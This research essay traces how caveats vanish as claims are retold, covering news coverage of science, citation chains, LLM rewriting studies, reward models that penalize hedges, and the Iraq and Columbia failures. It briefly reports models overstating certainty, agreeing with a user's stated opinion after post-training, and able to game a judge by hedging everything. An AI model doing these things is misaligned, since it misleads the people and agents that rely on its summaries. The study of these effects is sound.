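Wührl and colleagues had people rate 800 pairs, each matching a finding in a paper with a news report or tweet about it. Belem and colleagues later used the same collection when they asked models to rewrite findings as news. The level of certainty changed in 60% of pairs and rose in about 33%, which implies it fell in roughly 27%. Changes in scope were more lopsided. News reports were more general than the paper in 42.5% of pairs and more specific in 28.5%, while tweets were more general in 67.4% and more specific in 16.5%.

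Some of these changes are probably noise. Annotators agreed about certainty only slightly more often than they would by chance, so two equally certain sentences could easily get different labels. The researchers also selected pairs whose content matched closely, which would exclude the most distorted reports.

Other studies have found that news is often less certain than a paper's abstract. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, compared matched findings, and their results suggested that the news versions were less certain. Based on earlier research, they had expected journalists to remove hedges. Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, compared 1.1 million pairs and also found that journalists toned down findings from abstracts, but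 overstated findings from limitations sections.

This looks like the convergence that Ghafouri and Ferrara found in chains of models, since papers tend to present findings confidently in the abstract and hedge them in the limitations section. This explanation is plausible but untested.

The two results are also less independent than they seem, because Wright and colleagues measured certainty with Pei and Jurgens's model. They measured exaggeration with another model, from Wright and Augenstein's *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021), which calls detecting exaggeration very challenging and advises caution in using such models.

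The overstated limitations may matter more to a reader than the average. If a paper says that an effect might be due to poor measurement, a report that makes the effect sound certain leaves out the paper's reason for doubt.

### Citation as a chain inside science

Scientists can also strengthen a claim without any press office or journalist. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that muscle fibers produce β amyloid in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and that it injures them. β amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and the 675 citations between them, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

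Ten of the papers cited as evidence contained relevant experimental data. Four supported the claim, all from the same laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibers in 28 patients and at most five affected fibers in each of the other seven. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten. Greenberg calls this **citation bias**. Even the laboratory behind the supportive papers rarely cited its own results that didn't support the claim.

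Some papers cited evidence against the claim as support for it. One study had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Citing a real source but changing its meaning is called **citation diversion**.

Review articles then spread the claim further. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are routes from one paper to another through one or more citations. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths, including the one from A to C. By 2007, more than 220,000 paths supported the claim, and 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. Greenberg calls this spread **amplification** because the reviews contained no new data about the claim. The three citations that misdescribed the critical paper led to 7,848 supportive paths within ten years.

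A more specific version of the claim also lost its hedge. One paper suggested that deposits of β amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg calls this change from hypothesis to fact, without new evidence, **citation transmutation**. Of the 37 citations that supported this version, nine led to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

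A successful grant application shows how the result could affect a decision. It justified studying β amyloid by calling the build-up an early event, and cited two papers for this claim. One had proposed the idea as a hypothesis, and the other had called it likely and cited the first for support, so both citations rested on the same untested idea.

Greenberg studied how people came to accept the claim, not whether it was true. His method depends on judgments about what each paper meant, although a second investigator checked all the papers with experimental data. To test the effect of citation bias, he simulated a network in which supportive papers also cited equivalent critical evidence. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities (papers ranked highly by a standard measure of network influence), which showed that the citation pattern had made a contested claim look settled.

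Researchers' incentives differ from those of a press office but also favor firm claims. Researchers have little reason to keep writing about something they failed to find, and funding agencies look for a strong hypothesis that fits the published literature. Once a laboratory has a grant to study an idea, it also has a reason to interpret its results as support. Many authors may have trusted the reviews and never learned of the critical data.

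*Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) applied Greenberg's approach to the widely repeated claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and uses 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. It traced these figures through 3,693 documents. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in documents that gave no supporting data or didn't contain the figure.

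About 9% of the paths turned an uncertain statement into a firm one, for instance by changing "approximately 70%" to "70%", and around 8% did the reverse. At least for figures like these, repeated citation can weaken a claim almost as often as it strengthens it. But adding "approximately" does not restore the missing evidence. Using the available data, Puy and colleagues found that irrigation's share ranged from 18% to 50% for grain production, which they used to test the crop figure, and from 45% to 90% for water.

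## Whether caveats are lost to compression or to training

Language models may drop caveats because a short message has no room for them, or because training has taught the models to leave them out. Similarly, a press officer may change "is associated with" to "boosts" to shorten a sentence, or because they believe strong claims attract coverage. Someone who builds a system of agents needs to know which explanation is right. Longer summaries would help if the problem is length, but a model that has learned to avoid hedges may drop them from a long summary too.

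### The premises of each account

The compression account has three premises:

- A summary is shorter than its source, so it must omit something.
- A writer who has to cut keeps whatever matters most to the apparent topic.
- Caveats matter least to that topic. The drug sentence seems to be about drug X and relapse, so "40 patients" looks like background.

If all three hold, compression removes caveats before other content. This reasoning applies to human editors as much as to models, and it implies that a rewrite as long as its source should lose few caveats.

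The training account concerns post-training, in which developers further train a base model that has only learned to predict the next token in large collections of text. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of good answers, and then train it on judgments of its own answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns from their choices how to score answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from such comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, an automatic grader can mark answers right or wrong.

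This account also has three premises:

- Raters, reward models or graders give hedged answers lower scores.
- Training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.
- The habit carries over from answering questions to rewriting other people's statements.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, without new data, that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so a reward model learns to score confident assertions higher and the language model learns to produce them. Applying this to rewriting requires a separate assumption, that a model trained this way also drops caveats from its sources. "I'm not sure" in an answer expresses the model's own doubt, while "may" in a summary reports someone else's. A model could learn to hide its own doubt and still copy the doubt in a source.

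### What a dropped flag costs the receiver

Whatever the cause, no amount of later processing can undo the loss. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, makes this precise. Let $X$ be the source, $Y$ the message and $Z$ anything a receiver works out from the message alone. Then

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information one thing gives about another. In words, a receiver can't learn more about the source from a message than the message contains.

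Suppose a subagent reports ten claims, seven that it has verified and three that it flags as tentative. The orchestrator drops the flags and passes on ten plain sentences. If nothing in those sentences hints at which claims are tentative, a receiver that knows the overall proportion can do no better than treat each claim as 70% likely to be verified. A more capable model given the same ten sentences faces the same limit.

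The figure of 70% is right on average but doesn't help the receiver choose between claims. If the receiver should act only on claims that are at least 90% likely to be verified, it has to ignore all ten, including the seven verified ones. If the threshold is 60%, it acts on all ten, including the three tentative ones. With the flags, it would act on only the seven verified claims in both cases. A receiver that doesn't know the proportion may do worse still by treating all ten as verified.

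The inequality doesn't explain why the orchestrator dropped the flags, and keeping them would have cost very little. The average information in one flag is

$$-0.3\log_2 0.3-0.7\log_2 0.7\approx 0.88\text{ bits}$$

which is less than the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Ordinary language is less efficient than this, but the orchestrator could mark only the tentative claims. In a summary of 1,000 words with 50 claims, adding "may" to 15 of them would lengthen the text by 1.5%.

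A length limit alone therefore rarely forces a writer to drop a one-word hedge. Fuller caveats take more space, and a writer listing fifty findings might not have room for "one unreplicated preprint, 40 patients" after each. So compression is a more convincing explanation for the loss of sample sizes and test conditions than for the loss of "may".

### How the two accounts fit together

A summarizer with a length limit has to rank the contents of the source. Suppose piece $i$ takes up $\ell_i$ words and has a value $v_i$, which measures how much it contributes to the summarizer's objective. A reasonable approach is to include the pieces with the highest $v_i/\ell_i$ until the summary is full. The length limit determines how many pieces fit, while training and instructions determine their values.

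Since "may" is only one word, most summaries would keep it if the summarizer gave it even a modest value. If that value is close to zero, the summarizer drops the word when the length limit is tight. If training has made the value negative, the summarizer drops the word even when there is space. Compression and training can therefore be parts of the same explanation, and the most informative cases are those where a model doesn't need to shorten anything.

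### Rewrites of equal length

Belem and colleagues checked whether shortening could explain the certainty inflation they had found in single sentences. In a regression, shorter outputs were more likely to have become more certain, but rewriting a finding as news still increased inflation after they controlled for length, similarity in meaning and the model used. For several models, around 45–55% of the news rewrites within one word of the source's length were still more certain than the source, although the direction of change varied considerably between models and tasks.

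The correlation between short outputs and certainty is weaker evidence for compression than it seems, because deleting "may" shortens a sentence whatever made the model delete it. The matched-length comparison has the opposite weakness, because it can miss compression. If a rewrite adds "Scientists have discovered" but stays the same length as the source, it has to drop other words.

Some changes save no space. In one of the X-ray chains, an opacity "could represent" early pneumonia. In later versions, infiltrates "are suggested by" the opacity, and then infiltration "is evidenced by" it. Replacing "suggested" with "evidenced" makes the claim firmer without shortening it.

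Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on a task that didn't require them to shorten anything. The models described each of a set of simulated predictions with a label from a fixed list, such as the seven from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The labels often failed to follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty, even when the models were given the exact statistics. Some distortion may therefore come from a poor grasp of which words fit which strength of evidence. The scores measured only whether stronger evidence got stronger labels, so they don't show whether the models tend to overstate certainty.

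### Shortening by rewriting and by selection

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compares two ways of shortening transcripts, using 74 long Japanese YouTube videos about health. In one condition, a small model (Qwen2 7B) summarized each transcript. In another, a model copied out the health-related sentences unchanged.

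The summaries had a lower rate of conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "might" and "I wonder", but a higher rate of formal ones, such as "probably" and "possibility". Overall, hedges became rarer. The rate of hedges did not change significantly in the copied sentences. Both methods shorten a text, but only rewriting clearly reduced hedging, which suggests that shortening alone may not explain the loss. However, the researchers did not give the two kinds of output the same length.

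Copying whole sentences preserves only the hedges inside them. In eight videos that the researchers checked by hand, the model found 23% of the relevant sentences, so a caveat in its own sentence, such as "nobody has replicated this", could easily be lost.

The summaries also contained fewer words expressing certainty, so they did not simply sound more confident than the speakers. Some of the missing conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "kind of", may have been little more than fillers. But the rewriting affected how another model judged the videos. It mistook one of 64 misleading videos for a medically sound one when given full transcripts, nine when given the copied sentences, and 32 when given summaries.

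Wake and colleagues suggest that compression made misleading videos seem more coherent and authoritative. Part of the difference was that the model trusted videos more in general when it read summaries. It wrongly rejected two of the ten sound videos from their summaries, compared with six from their full transcripts. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few sound videos and a single researcher did the labeling.

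### Randomness, instructions and beliefs

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so a hedge could disappear by chance. To test this, Belem and colleagues repeated the scientific tasks with greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable next token. Distortion increased by 9–20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made claims more certain. Evidently, the model's most probable wording is often the firmer one, and random sampling sometimes preserves the hedge. In the translation loops of Mohamed and colleagues, by contrast, low randomness helped preserve factual accuracy. The greedy results show that models learn to make claims more certain, but not at which stage of training.

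With the basic prompts, the five models changed the certainty of 50.6% of the findings they paraphrased and 64.3% of those they rewrote as news. Both rates fell to around 40% when Belem and colleagues asked the models to preserve both certainty and meaning and not to hallucinate. All the prompts limited the output to one sentence, so the models were able to preserve certainty more often in that format than they did by default.

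The two general requests, unlike the request about certainty, left the imbalance between increases and decreases in place. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, a general request for accuracy made the results worse. These results fit the idea that a model keeps what seems important for the task. But even if some of the changes the judge flagged were false alarms, too many remained for a missing instruction to be the whole problem.

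Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they believe and weaken those they doubt. They asked the models how strongly they supported or opposed each scientific claim and found no meaningful link between the answers and the changes to the claims (Kendall's tau was about −0.1). In an earlier study, *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) similarly found that when GPT-4 assessed whether political statements were true, the assertiveness of its explanations was only very weakly related to its internal certainty.

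A more plausible alternative is that models learn the conventions of different kinds of writing before post-training begins. A base model trained on a lot of science journalism could learn to state findings firmly without raters rewarding it. Radiology reports follow stricter conventions for expressing doubt, which might help explain why Belem and colleagues found less distortion in single rewrites of X-ray sentences. This would also be an effect of training, but changing the raters would not remove it.

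### How reward models score hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of a penalty on hedging. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score possible openings to answers about national capitals.

| Kind of opening | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's" | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
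| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | −1.86 |

The reward model scored the emphatic openings well below the plain ones. If it simply gave higher scores to more confident text, the emphatic openings would have scored highest, so the results show a penalty on hedging more than a reward for emphasis.

Human choices in the reward model's training data also slightly favored texts without hedges. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic expressions were also more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%). In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models used more hedges than emphatic expressions when answering questions, while models after RLHF did the reverse. These are old models, and the versions within each family may have differed in ways besides RLHF.

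Newer reward models still penalize hedges. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and the top model in a standard ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before answers to questions on mathematics and general knowledge. All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, even though hedging a wrong answer improves it. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

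The penalty on hedged answers was fairly easy to reduce. As a reward model processes an answer, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. Fein and colleagues calculated how these numbers differ on average between hedged and direct answers, then subtracted that difference from the scoring. The bias shrank, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%, so accuracy on that test did not depend on the penalty. But they did not train language models with these reward models, so they can't say how much of the bias a language model would pick up.

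Training a reward model on different comparisons can also change how it responds to hedges. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), the preferred answers in one training set were longer and more hedged than the rejected ones. Training on this set raised the correlation between the reward model's preference for an answer and the number of extra hedges in it from 0.07, which is close to indifference, to 0.26. The preferred answers also differed in length and punctuation, so the hedges may not fully explain the change, but it still shows that a dislike of hedging is not a fixed property of reward models.

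### Graders that reward guessing

Right-or-wrong grading instead rewards guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Guessing has the higher expected score whenever the model has any chance of being right.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes subtracting $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

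$$p-\lambda(1-p)$$

from answering, which is more than zero only if $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, answering pays if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. With $\lambda=100$, the threshold is about 99%.

This explains less about hedges than about abstaining, though people sometimes treat it as a general explanation for overconfident writing. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "probably 42" the same score as "42", so it neither rewards nor penalizes the word "probably".

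Some developers penalize hedges deliberately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models in which a judge compares the claims in different captions. A model could exploit the judge by hedging everything, so the method sets an allowance for hedges based on the caption's length and multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$ (about 0.905) for each extra one. Five extra hedges reduce the reward by about 39%. The concern is reasonable, since a caption full of "possibly" is of little use, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether the image justifies the hedges.

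*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of training from that of length. It tests the open model Tülu 3 at successive stages of training. Confident errors made up 0.28% of the base model's answers, 1.16% after SFT, which trains on example answers, and 2.79% after DPO, which trains on preferences. Length can't explain this increase, because the answers stayed at about three tokens. However, an answer that short hardly has room for a hedge, and the study measures confidence by the probabilities the model gives to its answers, not by their wording. The first increase also came before any training on preferences, so post-training could make a model more confident even without a penalty from raters.

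### Why models also soften claims

Both accounts must explain the evidence that models tone claims down. The most assertive texts about sweeteners became more moderate in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, and Llama 3.3 weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them.

The reward scores reported by Zhou and colleagues can explain part of this. Plain statements scored higher than both hedged and emphatic ones, so a model trained on such scores would tend to turn "may reduce" and "undeniably reduces" into "reduces". Compression would have the same effect, since dropping "may" or "undeniably" shortens the text. The Japanese summaries had fewer tentative words and fewer words expressing certainty, which fits either explanation.

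Removing emphasis from a claim may not make readers more careful. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. Turning both emphatic and tentative claims into plain statements would therefore make the tentative ones sound confident.

Neither compression nor a training penalty on hedging explains why a model would add hedges. Changing "shows" to "suggests" saves no space, and a penalty on hedging should discourage it. Other training incentives could encourage it, such as preference data with many hedged answers or a judge that penalizes false claims but not vague ones. The training account is easier to defend if it is broadened to cover whatever wording a model's training rewarded, which may be firm on some subjects and cautious on others. However, the broader account predicts little about a model until someone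 has examined its training.

Reward models also favor vague answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared how four reward models and people judged pairs of answers to research questions, one specific and one vague. The models favored the vague answers more than people did and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. This does not show a preference for caution, because vague answers are not necessarily hedged. In one example, the specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers the risk of diabetes, while the vague one says that it "helps with weight" and "supports health". A model that learned to write like this would drop numbers and conditions without sounding less sure. If anything, the result supports the view that training removes caveats such as "40 patients".

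### A decisive experiment

Evidence about rewriting is missing. As Belem and colleagues point out, the comparisons between base models and models trained with RLHF used question answering, where a hedge expresses the model's own uncertainty. A better test would have several versions of one model rewrite the same texts at fixed lengths, then count the hedges that remain.

The open Olmo 3 family would suit this well. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes a base model and versions of it saved after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, as well as versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Comparing such versions can reveal changes in how a model responds to wording. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) made this comparison for two Olmo models and two other open models, and found that post-training made all four more likely to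 agree with a user's stated opinion.

The experiment could work as follows:

1. Researchers write several hundred invented reports of about 200 words, each with ten claims. Invented findings prevent models from falling back on wording they remember. Each claim is tentative in some copies of a report, plain in others and emphatic in the rest.
2. Every version of the model rewrites every report at 100%, 50% and 25% of its original length. The researchers keep generating until they have outputs within 5% of each target.
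3. All versions get the same prompt with a few worked examples, because base models don't follow instructions reliably. The researchers repeat the test with different examples, since an example that keeps or drops a hedge could teach the model to do likewise.
4. For each tentative claim that survives, they record whether its hedge survives too. They count lost claims and added hedges separately.

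The possible causes predict different rates of hedge retention.

| Cause | Base model, full length | Base model, short | Post-trained model, full length | Post-trained model, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | High | Low | High | Low |
| Post-training alone | High | High | Low | Low |
| Writing habits learned before post-training | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Compression and post-training together | High | Lower | Lower | Lowest |

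A base model might do badly simply because it is poor at summarizing. Researchers could check this without having the model write anything. They could show each version of the model a report and two possible summaries with the same number of words, such as "Drug X may reduce relapse" and "Drug X reduces relapse rates", and compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

Comparing stages would show when hedges start to disappear, but each stage changes many things at once. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers could train two copies of the version saved after SFT, one with an ordinary reward model and one with a reward model whose bias against hedges has been reduced using Fein and colleagues' method. If the second copy keeps more of the source's hedges in full-length rewrites, the penalty carries over from answering to rewriting. If both copies keep about the same number, penalties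 on "I'm not sure" would be a poor explanation for the loss of "may", at least in that model.

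## Uncertainty absorption in organizations

Organizations lost caveats long before language models existed. James March and Herbert Simon described one cause in *Organizations* (1958) and called it **uncertainty absorption**. It happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion instead of the evidence.

Suppose a maintenance inspector listens to a pump for a week and reports that a bearing is worn. Her manager can compare her report with others and consider how often she has been right. But he can't tell whether she heard a noise every day or only once, or which other explanations she ruled out. March and Simon argue that a receiver in this position has to judge the sender because he can't examine the evidence.

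Uncertainty disappears when someone turns observations into a conclusion, and more can disappear each time a later level summarizes that conclusion. March and Simon expected this to happen close to the source when the evidence is complicated and the organization has no good vocabulary for it. For example, someone listening to a pump has to turn the sound into a diagnosis almost immediately, while a bank balance can pass through five levels of management unchanged.

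### Why organizations need it

No director could read everything a company's staff observe. *Organizations* builds on Simon's view that people are "boundedly rational", meaning that they decide with limited knowledge and attention. *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019) discusses this view alongside his interest in specialization and channels of communication. People divide the work because of these limits, but a specialist saves the others time only if they can use her conclusions without repeating her analysis.

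Organizations also need people to act on the same assumptions. If the factory and the sales team each made their own forecast of demand, the company might build 800 machines and promise customers 1,200. The company therefore makes one forecast official, and everyone treats it as a fact, even if its author considers it a guess.

Whoever summarizes the evidence first has considerable influence, because colleagues can disbelieve the summary but can seldom check it. If a forecaster writes that demand will rise by 10%, other departments will hire for 10% growth, even though she has no authority over hiring. March and Simon noted that people can use uncertainty absorption deliberately to gain power, but the forecaster has this influence whether or not she wants it.

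### Lies, filtering and open summaries

Suppose a research assistant reads the preprint about drug X and reports to a hospital committee. She absorbs uncertainty if she weighs the evidence honestly, decides that the drug probably works, and writes "Drug X reduces relapse." She would be lying if she knew that the drug had failed and reported that it worked. She would be filtering bad news if she described the preprint with every caveat but, because the committee's chair likes the drug, left out a second study that found no benefit.

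An ordinary summary may contain the same sentence. If she attaches the preprint, the committee can still find out that there were only 40 patients, but someone needs the time and a reason to open the file, and a confident summary gives them less reason to.

### Intelligence on Iraqi weapons

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the British and American governments believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles, and both countries investigated what had gone wrong.

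In Britain, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) ran human sources, and the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), a group of senior officials, turned intelligence into assessments for ministers. The government drew on those assessments for a dossier it published in September 2002. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review after its chairman, compared the underlying reports with the JIC's assessments and traced how the government used them.

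Some of the uncertainty was lost before the JIC wrote anything. SIS had no agents with first-hand knowledge of Iraq's weapons programs, so most of the reports rested on inference. Most JIC members did not know the details of the chains that had brought them the information, or how little of what "reliable sources" provided was first-hand. The Iraq Inquiry cites the Butler Review's finding that over 80% of the influential human reports on Iraqi deception and concealment came from two main sources, one of which had supplied two-thirds. A reader who saw only the agreeing reports could easily have overestimated the support for them.

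Secrecy made checking even harder. In September 2002, SIS restricted one report so tightly that experts on the Defence Intelligence Staff could not see it, although it helped convince the JIC that Iraq was producing chemical and biological weapons. SIS withdrew the intelligence from that source in July 2003.

More caveats disappeared between the JIC's assessments and the public dossier. In March 2002, the JIC had called its knowledge of Iraq's arsenal "sporadic and patchy", The Independent reported. The Butler Review concluded that the dossier's failure to make such warnings clear enough was a "serious weakness", as quoted in Disarmament Diplomacy. For example, the dossier left out that the aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy would have needed substantial re-engineering before Iraq could use them in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. This omission made a nuclear purpose seem more likely.

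Tony Blair, the prime minister, told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". According to the review, as quoted by PBS (2004), this description may have reinforced the impression that the intelligence was firmer than it was. The dossier can explain what members of Parliament and the public believed, but not Blair's own confidence. Pullinger, in *What the Butler said*, compares Blair's statements to Parliament with the JIC's warnings in March and August.

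The dossier also appeared under the JIC's authority. According to the review, as quoted in The Independent, this put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. March and Simon's account would predict this, since readers who can't inspect the evidence have to rely on the reputation of whoever presents it.

In the United States, caveats were lost earlier, when analysts wrote the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate for policymakers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that in a few important cases analysts had built new assessments on earlier judgments without carrying forward their uncertainty, which the committee called "layering". The estimate also presented what analysts believed as if they knew it, according to the findings listed in the Los Angeles Times' *Question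 of Pressure Splits Panel*.

Layering can make a weak conclusion look strong even when every analyst is careful. Suppose that one analyst considers it 80% likely that a factory makes a certain chemical. A second takes this as settled and thinks it 80% likely that the chemical is for weapons. A third takes that as settled and thinks it 80% likely that the army has the weapons. The last report gives a figure of 80%, but the probability that all three judgments are right is only

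$$0.8\times0.8\times0.8\approx0.51$$

The Butler Review made no finding of layering in Britain, as an article published by the CIA points out, so the two countries' failures were not identical. Uncertainty absorption also does not fully explain either failure. The Senate committee also blamed groupthink, which led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof of weapons and to play down evidence against them. Clearer caveats would not have corrected a bias that most analysts shared. Deliberate deception is a weaker explanation for the British case, since the Arms Control Association reported that the Butler Review found no evidence of deliberate distortion.

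### The last flight of Columbia

The record of the space shuttle Columbia accident is more exact, because investigators could follow one analysis through several meetings and documents. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. The foam broke through the reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) that protected the wing's leading edge from heat. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

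The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA assessed the foam strike during the flight. Engineers used a model called Crater, which predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles. Similar equations suggested that the foam might penetrate the RCC. The engineers set both results aside, arguing that Crater usually overestimates damage and ignores a tough inner layer of the tiles, and that foam was too light to penetrate the RCC at the expected angles. But they believed the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces in Crater's test data (the later estimate was 400), so they had no experimental basis for assuming that the model would still overestimate damage.

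| Stage | What it conveyed | What had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| First calculations | Damage could go deeper than the tiles, and the foam might penetrate the RCC | |
| Slides for a briefing at 7:00 a.m. on January 24 | The title of a key slide promised "conservatism", and its last lines mentioned that the foam was far outside the test data | The prominence of the warning, and most of the concern about the RCC |
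| Spoken summary for senior managers at 8:00 a.m. | The analysis showed no burn-through, but there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, where it hit and at what angle | The use of Crater far outside its test data |
| Log entry at 8:59 a.m. | There appeared to be no safety-of-flight issue, but repairs after landing were likely | The uncertainty about size, location and angle |
| Official minutes of the 8:00 meeting | Nothing about the strike | The whole subject |

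The most important qualification, that the model might not apply at all, disappeared between the two morning meetings. The first briefing lasted 40 minutes, while the senior managers' discussion took about three. Don McCormack gave the spoken summary without bringing the engineers' charts. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, concluded that the strike might mean replacing some tiles but posed no danger to the flight. Mission Control had told the crew the night before that there was "absolutely no concern for entry".

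Once the managers reached this conclusion, they had less reason to look for evidence that might overturn it. On January 29, a senior NASA official accepted a military offer to photograph Columbia in orbit. The official gave the work low priority because the managers had decided that the strike was not a safety issue, and nobody took the photographs.

But the lost caveat can't explain everything. Ham had stopped a request for photographs on January 22, two days before the engineers presented their findings. A review before the previous flight had judged foam loss acceptable, and a trusted tile expert had assured managers, before any analysis, that this strike was only a maintenance problem. Later on January 22, another colleague wrote to Ham that foam could cause catastrophic damage and named the RCC panels among the critical areas. This suggests that even an intact caveat may do little when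 it contradicts what the reader already believes.

The case also complicates March and Simon's claim about influence. The engineers were closest to the evidence, but they could not get the photographs they wanted. Managers asked them to show a "mandatory" need, which was hard without photographs. The tile expert had more influence because he gave managers a quick, confident answer.

Other people at NASA filtered bad news. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the engineers' team, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal to seek photographs wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He never sent it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. Another engineer simulated landings with two flat tires and sent his favorable results to more people than his worst ones. McCormack's summary was different because he openly mentioned uncertainty and gave the engineers' own conclusion.

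Investigators examined the Iraq and Columbia cases because they ended badly. Organizations absorb uncertainty every day without obvious harm, so these cases show how doing so can contribute to a disaster but not how often it does.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

The British government accepted the Butler Review's conclusions in full, according to its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, which explains how the government would carry them out. The JIC added a box to the front page of its assessments that explains the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence. According to testimony in *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the Iraq Inquiry's report, the box lets the main judgments be clear while keeping the caveats beside them.

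American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007 and got its current vocabulary of probability in 2015. It requires them to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and distinguish evidence from assumptions. They also have to separate two things that people often confuse:

- **Likelihood** is the chance that something is true or will happen. The directive links seven levels of wording to ranges of probability, so "likely" means 55–80%.
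- **Confidence** is how well the evidence and reasoning support that judgment.

Someone who has tested a coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50% chance of winning, but with low confidence. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst could write, "Drug X is likely to reduce relapse. Our confidence is low because we have one unreplicated preprint." The second sentence helps the reader judge how easily new evidence might change the first.

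NASA's remedies relied more on independent review and better observation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized the use of slides in place of technical papers and said engineers should have given managers a quantified range of uncertainty. It recommended creating a technical authority independent of the shuttle program and training managers to handle emergencies. When shuttle flights resumed in 2005, crews also inspected the heat shield in orbit, so managers no longer had to rely on a model alone.

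Some evidence suggests that the wording rules help readers. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the directive's vocabulary on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time when the words appeared alone, and 66% of the time when the numbers followed in brackets. Providing the ranges through a link or a pop-up did not help much. A standard that defines "likely" in a separate document may therefore do little for someone who reads only the report.

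Analysts can also estimate likelihood well. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 Canadian forecasts and found them well calibrated, though they tended to be underconfident. But they did not compare the analysts with a similar group working without numerical probabilities, so the study can't show that stating numbers improved the forecasts. Neither study tested whether officials made better decisions. Readers also lose the information in a front-page box when somebody quotes a judgment without it.

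### Agents compared with organizations

An orchestrator resembles a manager in the ways that matter most to March and Simon's argument. It delegates to specialists and has limited space for their findings, so it often acts on their reports instead of the evidence. A subagent that reads a 60-page trial report and returns two sentences has the same kind of influence as the sales forecaster, even if the orchestrator formally makes every decision.

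Agents have no careers to protect, which removes some of the reasons people stay silent. The Columbia engineers told investigators that they feared ridicule if they raised contrary views, an explanation that makes little sense for a subagent. But post-training can have a similar effect, because it makes some models more likely to agree with a user's stated opinion. If an orchestrator prompts a subagent to "confirm that the drug is safe", the answer may be more reassuring than if the prompt were "what does the evidence show?" This prediction is based on experiments with users and may not hold for messages between agents.

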